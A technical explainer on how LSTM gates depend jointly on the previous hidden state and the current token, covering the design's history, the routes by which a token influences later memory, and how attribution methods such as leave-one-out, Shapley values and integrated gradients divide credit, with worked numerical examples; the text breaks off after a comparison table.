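# How LSTM gates depend on the previous hidden state and the current token, and why this makes recurrent models hard to explain

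## What an LSTM computes at each step

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, and each step takes as input the current item and a vector from the previous step. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM design in 1997, and by the mid-2010s it was commonly used for speech recognition, machine translation and handwriting recognition.

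An LSTM regulates its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale what stays in memory, what enters it and what comes out. The gates depend on both the current token and what the network has already processed. When an LSTM classifies a film review, a word can therefore affect the result through what it adds to memory and by changing how the gates scale the contributions of the words around it. Any measure of the word's importance has to account for both effects.

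### Tokens and the two states

Each item in the sequence is usually called a token. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. A network needs numbers, so a lookup table first turns each token into a vector $x_t$, called its embedding, where $t$ is the token's position. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained an LSTM to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using embeddings of 300 numbers and internal states of 168, which are moderate sizes by today's standards.

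The simplest recurrent network has one state, the hidden state $h_t$, and one equation:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ holds the input weights, which multiply the current token. The matrix $V$ holds the recurrent weights, which multiply the previous hidden state, and $b$ is the bias, a vector of constants. The function tanh squeezes every entry of the result into the range from −1 to 1. Training sets $W$, $V$ and $b$, which stay the same at every position. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) points out that a unit of this kind replaces its whole content at each step. Information that needs to last for fifty tokens therefore has to pass through fifty rounds of matrix multiplication and tanh.

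An LSTM keeps two vectors of equal length. The cell state $c_t$ is its internal memory, and each step keeps part of the old value and adds a new term to it. The hidden state $h_t$ is the LSTM's output at each step and an input to the next step. Both vectors start as zeros.

### The six equations

In the notation of Murdoch and colleagues, with the multiplication sign $\odot$ for multiplying two vectors entry by entry, one step of an LSTM is:

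$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The forget gate $f_t$ has one value for each entry of the cell state, and the fifth equation multiplies the old entry by that value. Despite the gate's name, a value near 1 keeps almost all of the entry. A value near 0 erases almost all of it, and 0.5 halves it.

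New content comes from the candidate $g_t$. Its entries lie between −1 and 1, so it can lower a memory entry as well as raise it. The input gate $i_t$, with values between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The update uses only the product $i_t \odot g_t$, so an entry receives almost no new content when either the input gate or the candidate is near 0, and the resulting cell state is the same in both cases. New content can change an entry by at most 1 per step, but these changes can accumulate over many steps, so the cell state has no fixed bound.

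The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state. The last equation applies tanh to the cell state and then multiplies each entry by its output gate, so hidden-state entries always lie between −1 and 1. A cell entry can hold a large value for many steps while its output gate stays near 0. During those steps, the value has almost no effect outside its own entry, because the gates and the candidate take $h_{t-1}$ as input, not $c_{t-1}$.

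The network can compute $f_t$, $i_t$, $o_t$ and $g_t$ in parallel because each depends only on $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. It then updates the cell state, and finally computes the hidden state. For a classification task like the film reviews, the hidden state after the final token goes into a softmax layer, which turns it into probabilities over the possible answers. A language model instead predicts the next token at every position, using the hidden state at that position.

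### One formula, four times

The first four equations are the same equation with different weights. Each one computes

$$\varphi(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $\varphi$ is the sigmoid for the three gates and tanh for the candidate. The candidate is in fact exactly the simple recurrent network of the earlier equation. An LSTM surrounds that network with a memory and adds three further copies of it, with a different squeezing function, to control the traffic.

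Written out for a single entry $j$ of the forget gate, the formula is

$$f_{t,j} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k W_{jk}\, x_{t,k} + \sum_k V_{jk}\, h_{t-1,k} + b_j\Big)$$

The second sum runs over every entry of the previous hidden state. $V$ is a full square matrix with one row and one column for each entry of the state, so every entry of $h_{t-1}$ can affect every entry of every gate and of the candidate, though training may leave some of the weights close to zero. In the film-review network, with 168 entries, each recurrent matrix has 168 × 168 = 28,224 weights, and the four together have 112,896. How much of one memory entry the network keeps can therefore depend on what passed through the output gate of any other entry at the previous step, not just its own.

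We call the gates' dependence on the previous hidden state, as well as the current token, the coupling. At the first step, $h_0$ is zero, so the term $V h_{t-1}$ vanishes and the gates depend only on the current token. From the second step on, $h_{t-1}$ depends on all the previous tokens, so every gate does too. Some newer recurrent models drop this term from their gates.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter for one entry of a forget gate in a network whose hidden state has two entries. The current token contributes $W x_t = 0.5$ to this gate entry, the bias is 0.3, and the recurrent weights are 3 and −2. Both rows of the table use the same token and differ only in the previous hidden state.

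| Previous hidden state | From the token and bias | From the hidden state | Sum | Forget gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| (−0.6, 0.5) | 0.8 | 3 × (−0.6) − 2 × 0.5 = −2.8 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

If the old cell entry was 2.0, the first context leaves 1.91 of it and the second leaves 0.24. Suppose the input gate is 0.5, the candidate 0.4 and the output gate 0.9 in both cases. (In a real LSTM these would also differ between contexts, for the same reason the forget gate does.) The new cell entry is then 2.11 after the first context and 0.44 after the second, and the new hidden-state entries are 0.87 and 0.37. The hidden-state entry goes into all the gates at the next step. We therefore can't say what this token does to memory without specifying what came before it.

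The token's share of the gate value also varies. Inside the brackets, the contributions of the token and the hidden state are added, and the token always supplies 0.5. After the sigmoid, the two contributions can no longer be separated. Without the token's 0.5, the gate would be 0.92 in the first context and 0.08 in the second, so the token raises it by about 0.03 in the first and 0.04 in the second. If the rest of the sum were −0.25, the same 0.5 would raise the gate by 0.12.

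The cause of the difference is saturation: the state of a gate or an activation close to its limit, where small changes of input barely move it. Raising the sum from 0 to 1 lifts a sigmoid gate from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it from 6 to 7 lifts the gate from 0.998 to 0.999. The derivative of the gate makes the same point exactly:

$$\frac{\partial f_{t,j}}{\partial h_{t-1,k}} = f_{t,j}\,(1 - f_{t,j})\,V_{jk}$$

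The factor $f(1-f)$ peaks at 0.25 when the gate is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the gate approaches 0 or 1. In the table it is about 0.05 for the first context and 0.10 for the second. The hidden state may still have helped set the gate even when the derivative is very small. In the first row, the hidden state contributed 2.2 of the sigmoid's input of 3.0, which gives a gate value of 0.95, where the gate hardly responds to small changes in the hidden state. Tanh also saturates, near −1 and 1, so the same caution applies to the candidate and to the squeezed cell state in the last equation.

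### How the design came about

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) addresses a problem in training recurrent networks. A recurrent network learns by passing an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by the product of a weight and the slope of the activation function. The signal grows exponentially with the number of steps if these factors are above 1 in absolute value, and fades exponentially if they are below 1. The slope of the logistic sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so the signal tends to fade when the weights are below 4.0 in absolute value. When the signal fades, the network cannot learn that a token at the start of a sequence affects an answer at the end.

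Hochreiter and Schmidhuber solved this by making the factor exactly 1. For a unit connected to itself, the only way to keep the factor at 1 whatever the unit's value is to make the unit linear and give the connection a weight of 1.0. The unit then holds its value unchanged from step to step. They called this the constant error carrousel, and the cell state developed from it. But once the unit also had connections to the rest of the network, the same incoming weight had to let some inputs in and keep others out, and the same outgoing weight had to release the stored value at some times and withhold it at others. Training therefore pushed each weight in conflicting directions. They concluded that reading and writing needed a more "context-sensitive mechanism", so they added an input gate and an output gate.

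The coupling is therefore deliberate, because a fixed weight could not vary with the context. In the 1997 formulas, the gates could take signals from input units, other memory cells and even other gates. According to Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, the original training method sent the error back only through the cell and cut it off at the other recurrent connections. The gates responded to earlier outputs, but the learning rule did not follow those dependencies back through time. Alex Graves and Schmidhuber later trained LSTMs with the full gradient, which includes these dependencies.

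The 1997 design had no forget gate. Its cell update was $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, which is the modern update with $f_t$ fixed at 1. This works when the data is split into separate sequences and the network is reset between them. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) showed in *Learning to Forget* that on a continuous stream with no marked ends, the cell state can grow without limit until the network breaks down. Their forget gate lets the network learn when to reset itself. In their tests, LSTMs with the gate easily solved continual versions of standard benchmark problems that LSTMs without it failed to solve.

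The forget gate made the LSTM's memory more useful but harder to follow. The 1997 cell had no forget gate, so content stored in memory at one step stayed at full strength, and later steps could only add to it. With a forget gate, each later step rescales the old content by an amount that depends on the previous hidden state and the current token.

Peephole connections, a later addition to the LSTM, link the cell directly to the gates. Without them, the gates receive information about the cell only through the hidden state, so they have no access to a cell entry whose output gate is shut. This hampers tasks that depend on exact timing, where the network has to count steps without producing output and then act. With peepholes, the sum inside the forget gate becomes $W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + p_f \odot c_{t-1} + b_f$. The vector $p_f$ multiplies entry by entry, so a peephole connects each gate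 value only to its own cell entry, whereas the recurrent weights connect it to the whole hidden state. Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, reported that an LSTM with peepholes could learn to distinguish sequences of spikes spaced 50 steps apart from sequences spaced 49 steps apart.

A simpler relative followed in 2014, when Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced what became known as the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It has a single state and two gates, an update gate $z_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$:

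$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + V (r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$

The GRU's update gate combines the roles of the forget and input gates, since keeping more of the old state means taking in less of the new. The reset gate can exclude the previous state from the new content $\tilde{h}_t$. The GRU has no separate cell or output gate, so its whole state is visible at every step. Both gates are sigmoids of weighted sums of $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, so they also depend jointly on the current token and the previous hidden state. Chung and colleagues compared GRUs and LSTMs of about equal size on music and speech data and could not determine which was better in general. Both clearly outperformed the simple recurrent network on the speech data, but all three performed similarly on the music data.

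The standard form of the LSTM has changed slightly. In 2014 and 2015, both Chung and colleagues and Greff and colleagues used an LSTM with peepholes as their reference. Peepholes did not catch on widely, and the standard form today, given by the six equations above, has a forget gate, an input gate and an output gate but no peepholes. Greff and colleagues also compared their reference model with eight variants that each changed one thing, using 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None of the variants improved on it significantly. The most critical parts were the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state before output. However, none of the variants removed the recurrent weights from the gates, so the study doesn't show how much an LSTM benefits from gates that depend on the previous hidden state.

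### Layers, and what an explanation is of

Many LSTMs have several layers. The first layer takes the embeddings as its input $x_t$, and each layer above it takes the hidden state that the layer below computed at the same step. The equations are the same in every layer, but from the second layer up, $W$ multiplies a vector that already depends on the word at position $t$ and all the words before it. Even the part of an upper-layer gate that is computed from $x_t$ alone therefore depends on the earlier words.

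In one sense the six equations explain every prediction completely, because anyone with the weights and the input can redo the arithmetic and get the same output. But the film-review network has about 315,000 weights in its LSTM layer, including biases, and a reader could not learn from a printout of the computation why the network classified a review as negative. People who ask for an explanation usually want one of two other things.

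People who want an LSTM explained often want an attribution, which scores each input token by how much it contributed to one prediction. In a review classified as negative, "dull" might get a large negative score and "the" a score near zero. The same word can get a different score in another sentence. Others want a description of the mechanism: which parts of the network store what, which tokens open or close which gates, and how the stored content leads to the output. Murdoch and colleagues divide earlier research on LSTMs the same way, into work that computes importance scores for words and work that follows raw gate activations along a sequence.

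For a linear model, the two requests have the same answer. A classifier that adds up the word vectors of a review and multiplies the sum by one set of weights gives each word a fixed contribution. Those contributions, plus a constant, determine the prediction, so listing them describes the mechanism in full. Murdoch and colleagues trained a simple model of this sort on the same film reviews and got 83.2 per cent of them right, against 87.2 per cent for the LSTM. In the LSTM, unlike the linear model, a word's effect can depend on its neighbours, and a score for each token has to express that effect as a single number.

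## The routes by which one token reaches later states

Each step of an LSTM adds a term to the cell state, so the memory at the end of a sequence is a sum with one term per token. A classifier that adds up word vectors also computes such a sum, but each word's contribution to it is fixed. In an LSTM, a token's contribution also depends on the other tokens, because the gates that scale it are computed from both the previous hidden state and the current token.

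### The unrolled sum

The cell state starts at zero, so after the first token it holds only what the first step wrote, $c_1 = i_1 \odot g_1$. Each later step scales the old content and adds its own:

$$c_2 = f_2 \odot i_1 \odot g_1 + i_2 \odot g_2$$

$$c_3 = f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot g_1 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot g_2 + i_3 \odot g_3$$

After $T$ tokens the pattern is

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

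where the product multiplies the forget gates entry by entry and equals 1 for the last token, which no forget gate has yet scaled. Term $j$ is the content that step $j$ wrote, reduced by every later forget gate. Influence of this kind, which stays in the cell state and changes only when a forget gate scales it, travels by what we call the direct route.

The formula is exact, and its terms can be read as a list of what each token contributed. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used this reading to score the importance of words. To test the scores, they extracted high-scoring phrases from a trained LSTM and classified new reviews just by searching for those phrases. On Yelp reviews, this method got 86.5 per cent right, against 95.3 per cent for the LSTM itself. Scores that ignored the later forget gates gave 81.2 per cent, and scores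 based on gradients gave 65.0 per cent. The terms of the sum therefore hold useful information about which words matter. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, start from the same formula and treat the gate products as weights on the candidates.

But term $j$ depends on all $T$ tokens, not just token $j$. Because of the coupling, $i_j$ and $g_j$ depend on all the tokens up to $j$, and each later forget gate $f_k$ depends on all the tokens up to $k$. In the three-token case, $i_1 \odot g_1$ depends only on the first token, but the full first term also contains $f_2$ and $f_3$, and $f_3$ depends on all three tokens. The last term, $i_3 \odot g_3$, also depends on all three. The index $j$ gives the step at which the content entered memory, but several tokens may have determined how much entered and how much survived.

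The terms of the unrolled sum can mislead when a token erases memory. Suppose the first token writes 0.8 to a cell entry, and the second sets the forget gate to 0.1 and writes nothing. The entry drops to 0.08. The first token's term is then 0.08 and the second token's term is 0, even though deleting the second token would leave the entry at 0.8.

A token can also change what a later token writes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on sequences of distracting symbols with two relevant symbols, each either X or Y, at least 30 steps apart. The network had to report the order of the relevant symbols, and on average it got 1 test sequence in 2,560 wrong. They describe a typical solution in which the cell stores the first symbol as a positive value for X or a negative value for Y. When the second symbol arrives, the output gate opens and the stored value feeds back into the cell's own candidate.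 An X followed by a Y leaves a positive value because the X counts twice, once as stored content and once through the feedback. In the unrolled sum, X's contribution through the feedback is part of the term for Y.

### How a change in memory spreads

A derivative separates the ways in which old memory affects new memory. Consider a small change in $c_{t-1}$ and its effect on $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. The old cell state appears openly in the first product, and changing it there changes $c_t$ by $f_t$ times as much. It also appears indirectly, because $h_{t-1} = o_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})$ is an input to $f_t$, $i_t$ and $g_t$. Influence that passes through the hidden state into later gates and candidates travels by the hidden-state route. The product rule and the chain rule give both parts:

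$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(f_t) + M_t D_{t-1}$$

$$D_{t-1} = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_{t-1} \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_{t-1}))\big)$$

$$M_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1-f_t)\big)V_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(g_t \odot i_t \odot (1-i_t)\big)V_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t \odot (1-g_t^2)\big)V_g$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}$ places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix that is zero elsewhere. The matrix $D_{t-1}$ measures how strongly a change in memory affects the hidden state. A diagonal entry is close to zero when its output gate is shut or its tanh is saturated.

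The hidden state enters the cell update in three places, and each gives one term of $M_t$. Through $V_f$, it changes how much old content the cell keeps, with an effect proportional to that content, $c_{t-1}$. Through $V_i$, it changes how much of the candidate enters, with an effect proportional to the candidate. Through $V_g$, it changes the candidate itself, with an effect proportional to the input gate. The direct part, $\mathrm{diag}(f_t)$, connects each memory entry only to itself, while $M_t$, like the recurrent weights, can connect every entry to every other.

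It would be natural to multiply these one-step derivatives together to cover a longer span, but that would leave out the output gate. The gate $o_t$ also takes $h_{t-1}$ as input. A change in $h_{t-1}$ can therefore alter $h_t$ without altering $c_t$ at all, and the altered $h_t$ goes into the gates at step $t+1$. The cell state on its own doesn't determine what happens next, so we have to follow the pair $(c, h)$. Writing $\delta$ for a small change, with the tokens held fixed:

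$$\delta c_t = \mathrm{diag}(f_t)\,\delta c_{t-1} + M_t\,\delta h_{t-1}$$

$$\delta h_t = D_t\,\delta c_t + \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(c_t) \odot o_t \odot (1-o_t)\big)V_o\,\delta h_{t-1}$$

*h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) derives the same pair of equations in a study of how LSTMs learn. It splits each step into a matrix for the cell-state path and a matrix for the paths through the hidden state, and compares how large the two can become. Along the direct route, only forget gates multiply a change, and they never exceed 1. Along the hidden-state route, a recurrent weight multiplies the change at every step, and recurrent weights have no upper limit. If the weights are large, the product over many steps can grow quickly and become much larger than the direct part.

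However, large weights don't guarantee this, because they also tend to saturate the gates, which shrinks the factors $f(1-f)$ and $i(1-i)$. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted the same effect in simple recurrent networks with sigmoid units, where the slope falls towards zero faster than the weight grows. The equations alone don't determine which route dominates in a given network, and the dominant route can change from one token to the next.

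### Counting the routes

In an LSTM with a single memory entry, a change in $c_{t-1}$ can reach $c_t$ in four ways: directly, or through the hidden state and then the forget gate, the input gate or the candidate. Over $n$ steps there are at least $4^n$ routes, which is more than a trillion for twenty steps. The output gate adds further routes when there are two or more steps. For example, there are 19 routes from $c_1$ to $c_3$. Sixteen combine the four ways above, and the other three go from $h_1$ through the output gate $o_2$ to $h_2$, and then through $f_3$, $i_3$ or $g_3$.

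A network of ordinary width has many more routes. In the film-review LSTM with 168 memory entries, a change in one entry can reach the memory at the next step by 505 routes. One is direct, and three run through the hidden state to each of the 168 entries.

A sentence beginning "either Socrates is mortal" makes a later "or" likely. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) uses this example to explain why one word's influence on another is hard to measure directly, since the network applies many nonlinear functions between them. Only three steps separate the memory after "either" from the memory after "mortal", but even an LSTM whose memory has only one entry has 91 routes between them.

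By the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives along each route and adding the products over all routes gives the total derivative of an output with respect to a token. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) requires any natural division of influence into paths to satisfy this equality, and applies it to how LSTMs match verbs to singular and plural subjects. The paper acknowledges that the number of paths is exponentially large, but notes that the connections between individual neurons are often sparse because many of the operations between gates work entry by entry.

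Many routes carry almost no influence, because a gate is saturated, an output gate is shut or a recurrent weight is close to zero. The number of routes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a particular prediction is to explain. If a few routes carried nearly all the influence, a person could list them, but checking whether this is so requires measurements on trained networks.

### A two-token example

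A one-entry LSTM with two tokens is small enough to check every number by hand. The first token leaves the cell state at $c_1 = 0.8$. The output gate is fully open, $o_1 = 1$, so $h_1 = \tanh(0.8) = 0.664$. At the second step, the forget gate is 0.9 and the candidate is 0.8, and to keep things simple neither depends on $h_1$. The input gate does. The second token and the bias together contribute 2 to its sum, and the recurrent weight is −6:

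$$i_2 = \sigma(2 - 6 \times 0.664) = 0.121$$

$$c_2 = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.121 \times 0.8 = 0.720 + 0.097 = 0.817$$

The first token has nearly shut the input gate for the second. How much of the 0.817 is due to each token?

The unrolled sum gives 0.720 for the first token and 0.097 for the second. These are the amounts that entered memory at each step and remained at the end.

Another approach, leave-one-out, removes one token and measures how much the result changes. This requires a definition of removal. Here, a removed token writes nothing to memory, and the forget gate at the second step stays at 0.9. Without the second token, the final memory is 0.720, so the second token's effect is 0.097. Without the first token, $h_1$ is 0 and the input gate opens to $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, so the second token writes $0.881 \times 0.8 = 0.705$. Removing the first token therefore lowers the memory by only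 $0.817 - 0.705 = 0.112$, because the second token's larger write replaces most of what was lost.

The two leave-one-out effects add up to 0.209, far below 0.817. Shapley values are a way of dividing the whole amount. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earn together. The method adds the players one at a time, records how much each raises the total, and averages over all possible orders. With two tokens there are two orders:

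- If the first token comes in first, it adds 0.720, and the second token then adds 0.097.
- If the second token comes in first, it adds 0.705, and the first token then adds 0.112.

The averages are 0.416 for the first token and 0.401 for the second. "Order" here means the order in which the calculation brings in the tokens, whose positions in the sequence don't change.

| Question | First token | Second token | Total |
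|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the final memory entered at this token's step? | 0.720 | 0.097 | 0.817 |
| How much would the final memory fall without this token? | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.209 |
| How much does this token add, averaged over both orders? | 0.416 | 0.401 | 0.817 |

In the first row, the first token is over seven times as important as the second, while in the other two rows they are nearly equal. All three rows come from the same arithmetic, and each is right for a different question. The first row shows where the stored content came from. The second shows whether the output would hold if a word were removed. The third gives scores that add up to the result and treat the tokens alike.

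The differences between the rows come from the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Alone, the first token would leave 0.720 and the second 0.705. Together they leave 0.817, so the interaction is

$$0.817 - 0.720 - 0.705 = -0.608$$

The interaction between the two tokens, −0.608, is larger in magnitude than either Shapley value. The unrolled sum puts all of it in the second token's term, reducing that term from 0.705 to 0.097. Leave-one-out subtracts it from both tokens, which is why its total falls short, and Shapley values split it equally between them. No calculation can settle which token the interaction belongs to, because it exists only when both are present.

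Closing the first output gate confirms that the coupling causes the disagreement. With $o_1 = 0$, the hidden state is 0, so the input gate is 0.881 regardless of the first token, and the final memory is $0.720 + 0.705 = 1.425$. All three methods now give 0.720 and 0.705, and the interaction is zero.

The agreement depends partly on how we define removal. If removing the second token meant deleting its step, no forget gate would shrink the old content, and the memory would stay at 0.8. In the original example, with the output gate open, the second token's leave-one-out effect would then be 0.017 instead of 0.097. Forget gates make tokens interact even without the coupling, because the second token's gate multiplies what the first token wrote. The coupling adds another kind of interaction, because the first token also changes the gate values at the second token's step.

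The derivative answers yet another question: what happens if $c_1$ changes very slightly? The direct route contributes the forget gate, 0.9. The hidden-state route passes through the input gate:

$$g_2 \times i_2(1-i_2) \times (-6) \times (1-\tanh^2(0.8)) = 0.8 \times 0.106 \times (-6) \times 0.559 = -0.285$$

The total is 0.615, so raising $c_1$ by 0.01 raises $c_2$ by about 0.006. The two routes have opposite signs here because storing more from the first token makes the cell take in less from the second.

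This slope poorly predicts the effect of removing the first token. At a constant slope of 0.615, lowering $c_1$ from 0.8 to 0 would lower $c_2$ by 0.49, but the real drop is 0.112. The slope isn't constant because the input gate goes from nearly open to nearly shut as $c_1$ rises from 0 to 0.8. Over that range, $c_2$ climbs from 0.705 to 0.736, falls to 0.701, then climbs to 0.817, so for some middle values of $c_1$, storing more from the first token lowers the final memory.

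Exact calculations require much more computation as inputs get longer. Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-word sentence means running the network on every subset of the words, which takes 1,048,576 runs. Interactions can also involve three or more tokens. Murdoch and colleagues describe the gates as a way for variables to interact. Their method, contextual decomposition, is one of several that use fixed rules to divide the joint effects inside the network with much less computation.

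### The two routes in training

LSTMs learn from error signals that travel backwards along the same routes, and researchers have cut one route or the other to see what happens. The original training method already cut the hidden-state route. The 1997 design had no forget gate, so the direct part of the derivative was exactly 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set the remaining terms, which pass through the input gate and the candidate, to zero. An error signal that reached a gate could still change the weights leading into that gate.

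Some trained networks relied on the hidden-state route when they ran forwards, although the learning rule sent no error signals back along it. Another typical solution to the task with X and Y depended on this route, through the connection from the cell's output to its input gate. This connection let the gate take one value when a symbol arrived at an empty memory and a different value when the memory already held something.

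Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tried a few runs with the full gradient and found no significant difference. They explained that error signals outside the memory cells tend to vanish quickly anyway. But they expected the truncated method to struggle with problems where the network has to determine whether two widely separated inputs are the same or different. Storing just one of the inputs doesn't reduce the error, so the network can't learn the task in stages.

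Kanuparthi and colleagues trained LSTMs with the full gradient, except that they randomly blocked the error signal's routes through the hidden state. Their main test was a copying task, in which the network reads ten symbols, waits, and then reproduces them. With a delay of 300 steps, ordinary training reached about 82 per cent accuracy at best, and many runs did much worse. With a blocking probability of 0.25 or 0.5 at each step, training reached 100 per cent. Blocking also improved accuracy at delays longer than those in training. After training with a delay of 100 steps, an ordinary LSTM was 64.9 per cent accurate at a delay of 200, compared with 90.7 per cent for one trained with a blocking probability of 0.25.

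Blocking the cell state had the opposite effect. With a delay of 100, the networks had not learned the copying task after 500 passes through the data, whereas ordinary LSTMs mostly needed about 150. When the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, no run got above 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.5 per cent for ordinary training.

These results suggest that the direct route carries most of the useful learning signal in tasks that consist of holding something in memory for a long time. That would help explain LSTMs through the unrolled sum, but the stored symbols in a copying task hardly need to interact, and Kanuparthi and colleagues saw no benefit from their method in language modelling. As in 1997, the blocking applied only to the backward pass, so the experiments show which route helped the networks to learn, but not how much the trained networks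 used the hidden-state route when making predictions.

### "The gates decide what to keep"

LSTMs are often explained briefly by saying that the gates decide what to keep and what to forget. Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, argues that this explanation moves the difficulty from the network to its gates. If simple recurrent networks have trouble learning what to remember over long spans, it is unclear why gates with the same structure should learn this more easily. The title refers to a faulty explanation of vision, in which a small observer inside the head watches the images from the eyes, leaving unexplained how the observer sees.

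Fan backs this up with a derivation. Let $L$ be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The learning signal for a forget gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_t} \odot c_{t-1}$$

The first factor has to travel back from the end of the sequence to step $t$. Forget gates near 1 would let this signal through, but early in training the gates at later steps haven't yet learned to stay near 1. The signal that would train a gate to preserve memory may therefore fade before it reaches step $t$. The factor $f_t(1-f_t)$ then shrinks it further on the way to the gate's weights.

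To test whether this matters in practice, Fan trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to classify sequences by whether their first and last tokens differed. Those two tokens were each 0 or 1, and everything between them was noise. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected similar problems to be hard. The answer depends entirely on the interaction between the two tokens, because neither alone gives any information about it. The networks had 10 hidden units, and Fan ran 25 trials of each network type at each sequence length.

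All three types learned the task on short sequences. As the sequences grew longer, the simple networks soon dropped to chance. The GRUs lasted longer and the LSTMs longer still, but both eventually dropped to chance too. Fan changed the training data so that both informative tokens fell within the last ten positions in 40 per cent of the sequences. The test sequences stayed as hard as before. The GRUs and LSTMs now remained accurate at much greater lengths, while the simple networks stayed near chance on long sequences even with 24 hidden units. Gates helped once the data contained examples with informative tokens near the end, from which the network could learn when to open and close them.

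A further experiment used two pairs of informative tokens, but only one pair appeared in the short examples. Accuracy also improved on the other pair, but less. Fan suggests that the networks had learned to carry memory across the noise tokens, which both pairs shared, but still needed examples of the informative tokens to recognise which ones to store.

The thesis also examines one successful GRU, trained on sequences of 100 tokens. After training, its update gate favoured keeping the old state at noise tokens and writing new content at informative ones. In this case, it is fair to say that the gates control what the network keeps. But the evidence is an average over all occurrences of each kind of token, so it doesn't separate the current token's effect on the gate from the hidden state's. Fan also cautions that the task is artificial and has none of the structure of language.

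The same analysis gave less clear results for an LSTM. Its hidden state changed a lot at informative tokens and little at noise tokens, much as in the GRU. The forget gate tended to rise at noise tokens, which is consistent with keeping memory, but its values at informative tokens were hard to interpret. Fan attributes this to the LSTM's design, in which each update depends jointly on the forget gate, the input gate, the candidate and the output gate.

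## Methods that divide credit through the gates

From the second step on, an LSTM multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on earlier tokens: the forget gate and the old cell state, the input gate and the candidate, and the output gate and the tanh of the cell state. A method that scores tokens has to divide the value of each product between its two factors before it can trace either factor further back. There is more than one way to do this. If an input gate of 0.5 scales a candidate of 0.6 down to 0.3, the method can give the candidate all 0.3, give each factor 0.15, or give the candidate 0.6 and the gate −0.3 for the amount it blocked.

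*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes attribution methods by how they allocate the effects of individual input variables and the joint effects of several variables. Gates produce many joint effects, and the methods below differ mainly in which variables they assign these effects to.

### Gradients, paths and deletion

Three general methods need no knowledge of the LSTM's structure. Write $F$ for the score that the network computes for one class before the softmax. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of a token's embedding by the slope of $F$ at that entry, and adds up the results:

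$$R_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}$$

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$R_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_t}\, d\alpha$$

Occlusion replaces a token's embedding with zeros, runs the network again and records the drop:

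$$R_t = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

A single gated product shows how they differ. Suppose the input gate is $\sigma(u)$ with $u = 4$ and the candidate is $\tanh(v)$ with $v = 1$. The gate is then 0.982, the candidate is 0.762, and the content written to memory is their product, 0.748. In the table, $u$ and $v$ are the inputs, and zero is both the baseline and the value that replaces a deleted input.

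| Method | Credit to the gate's input | Credit to the candidate's input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.610 | 0.748 |
| Occlusion | 0.367 | 0.748 | 1.115 |

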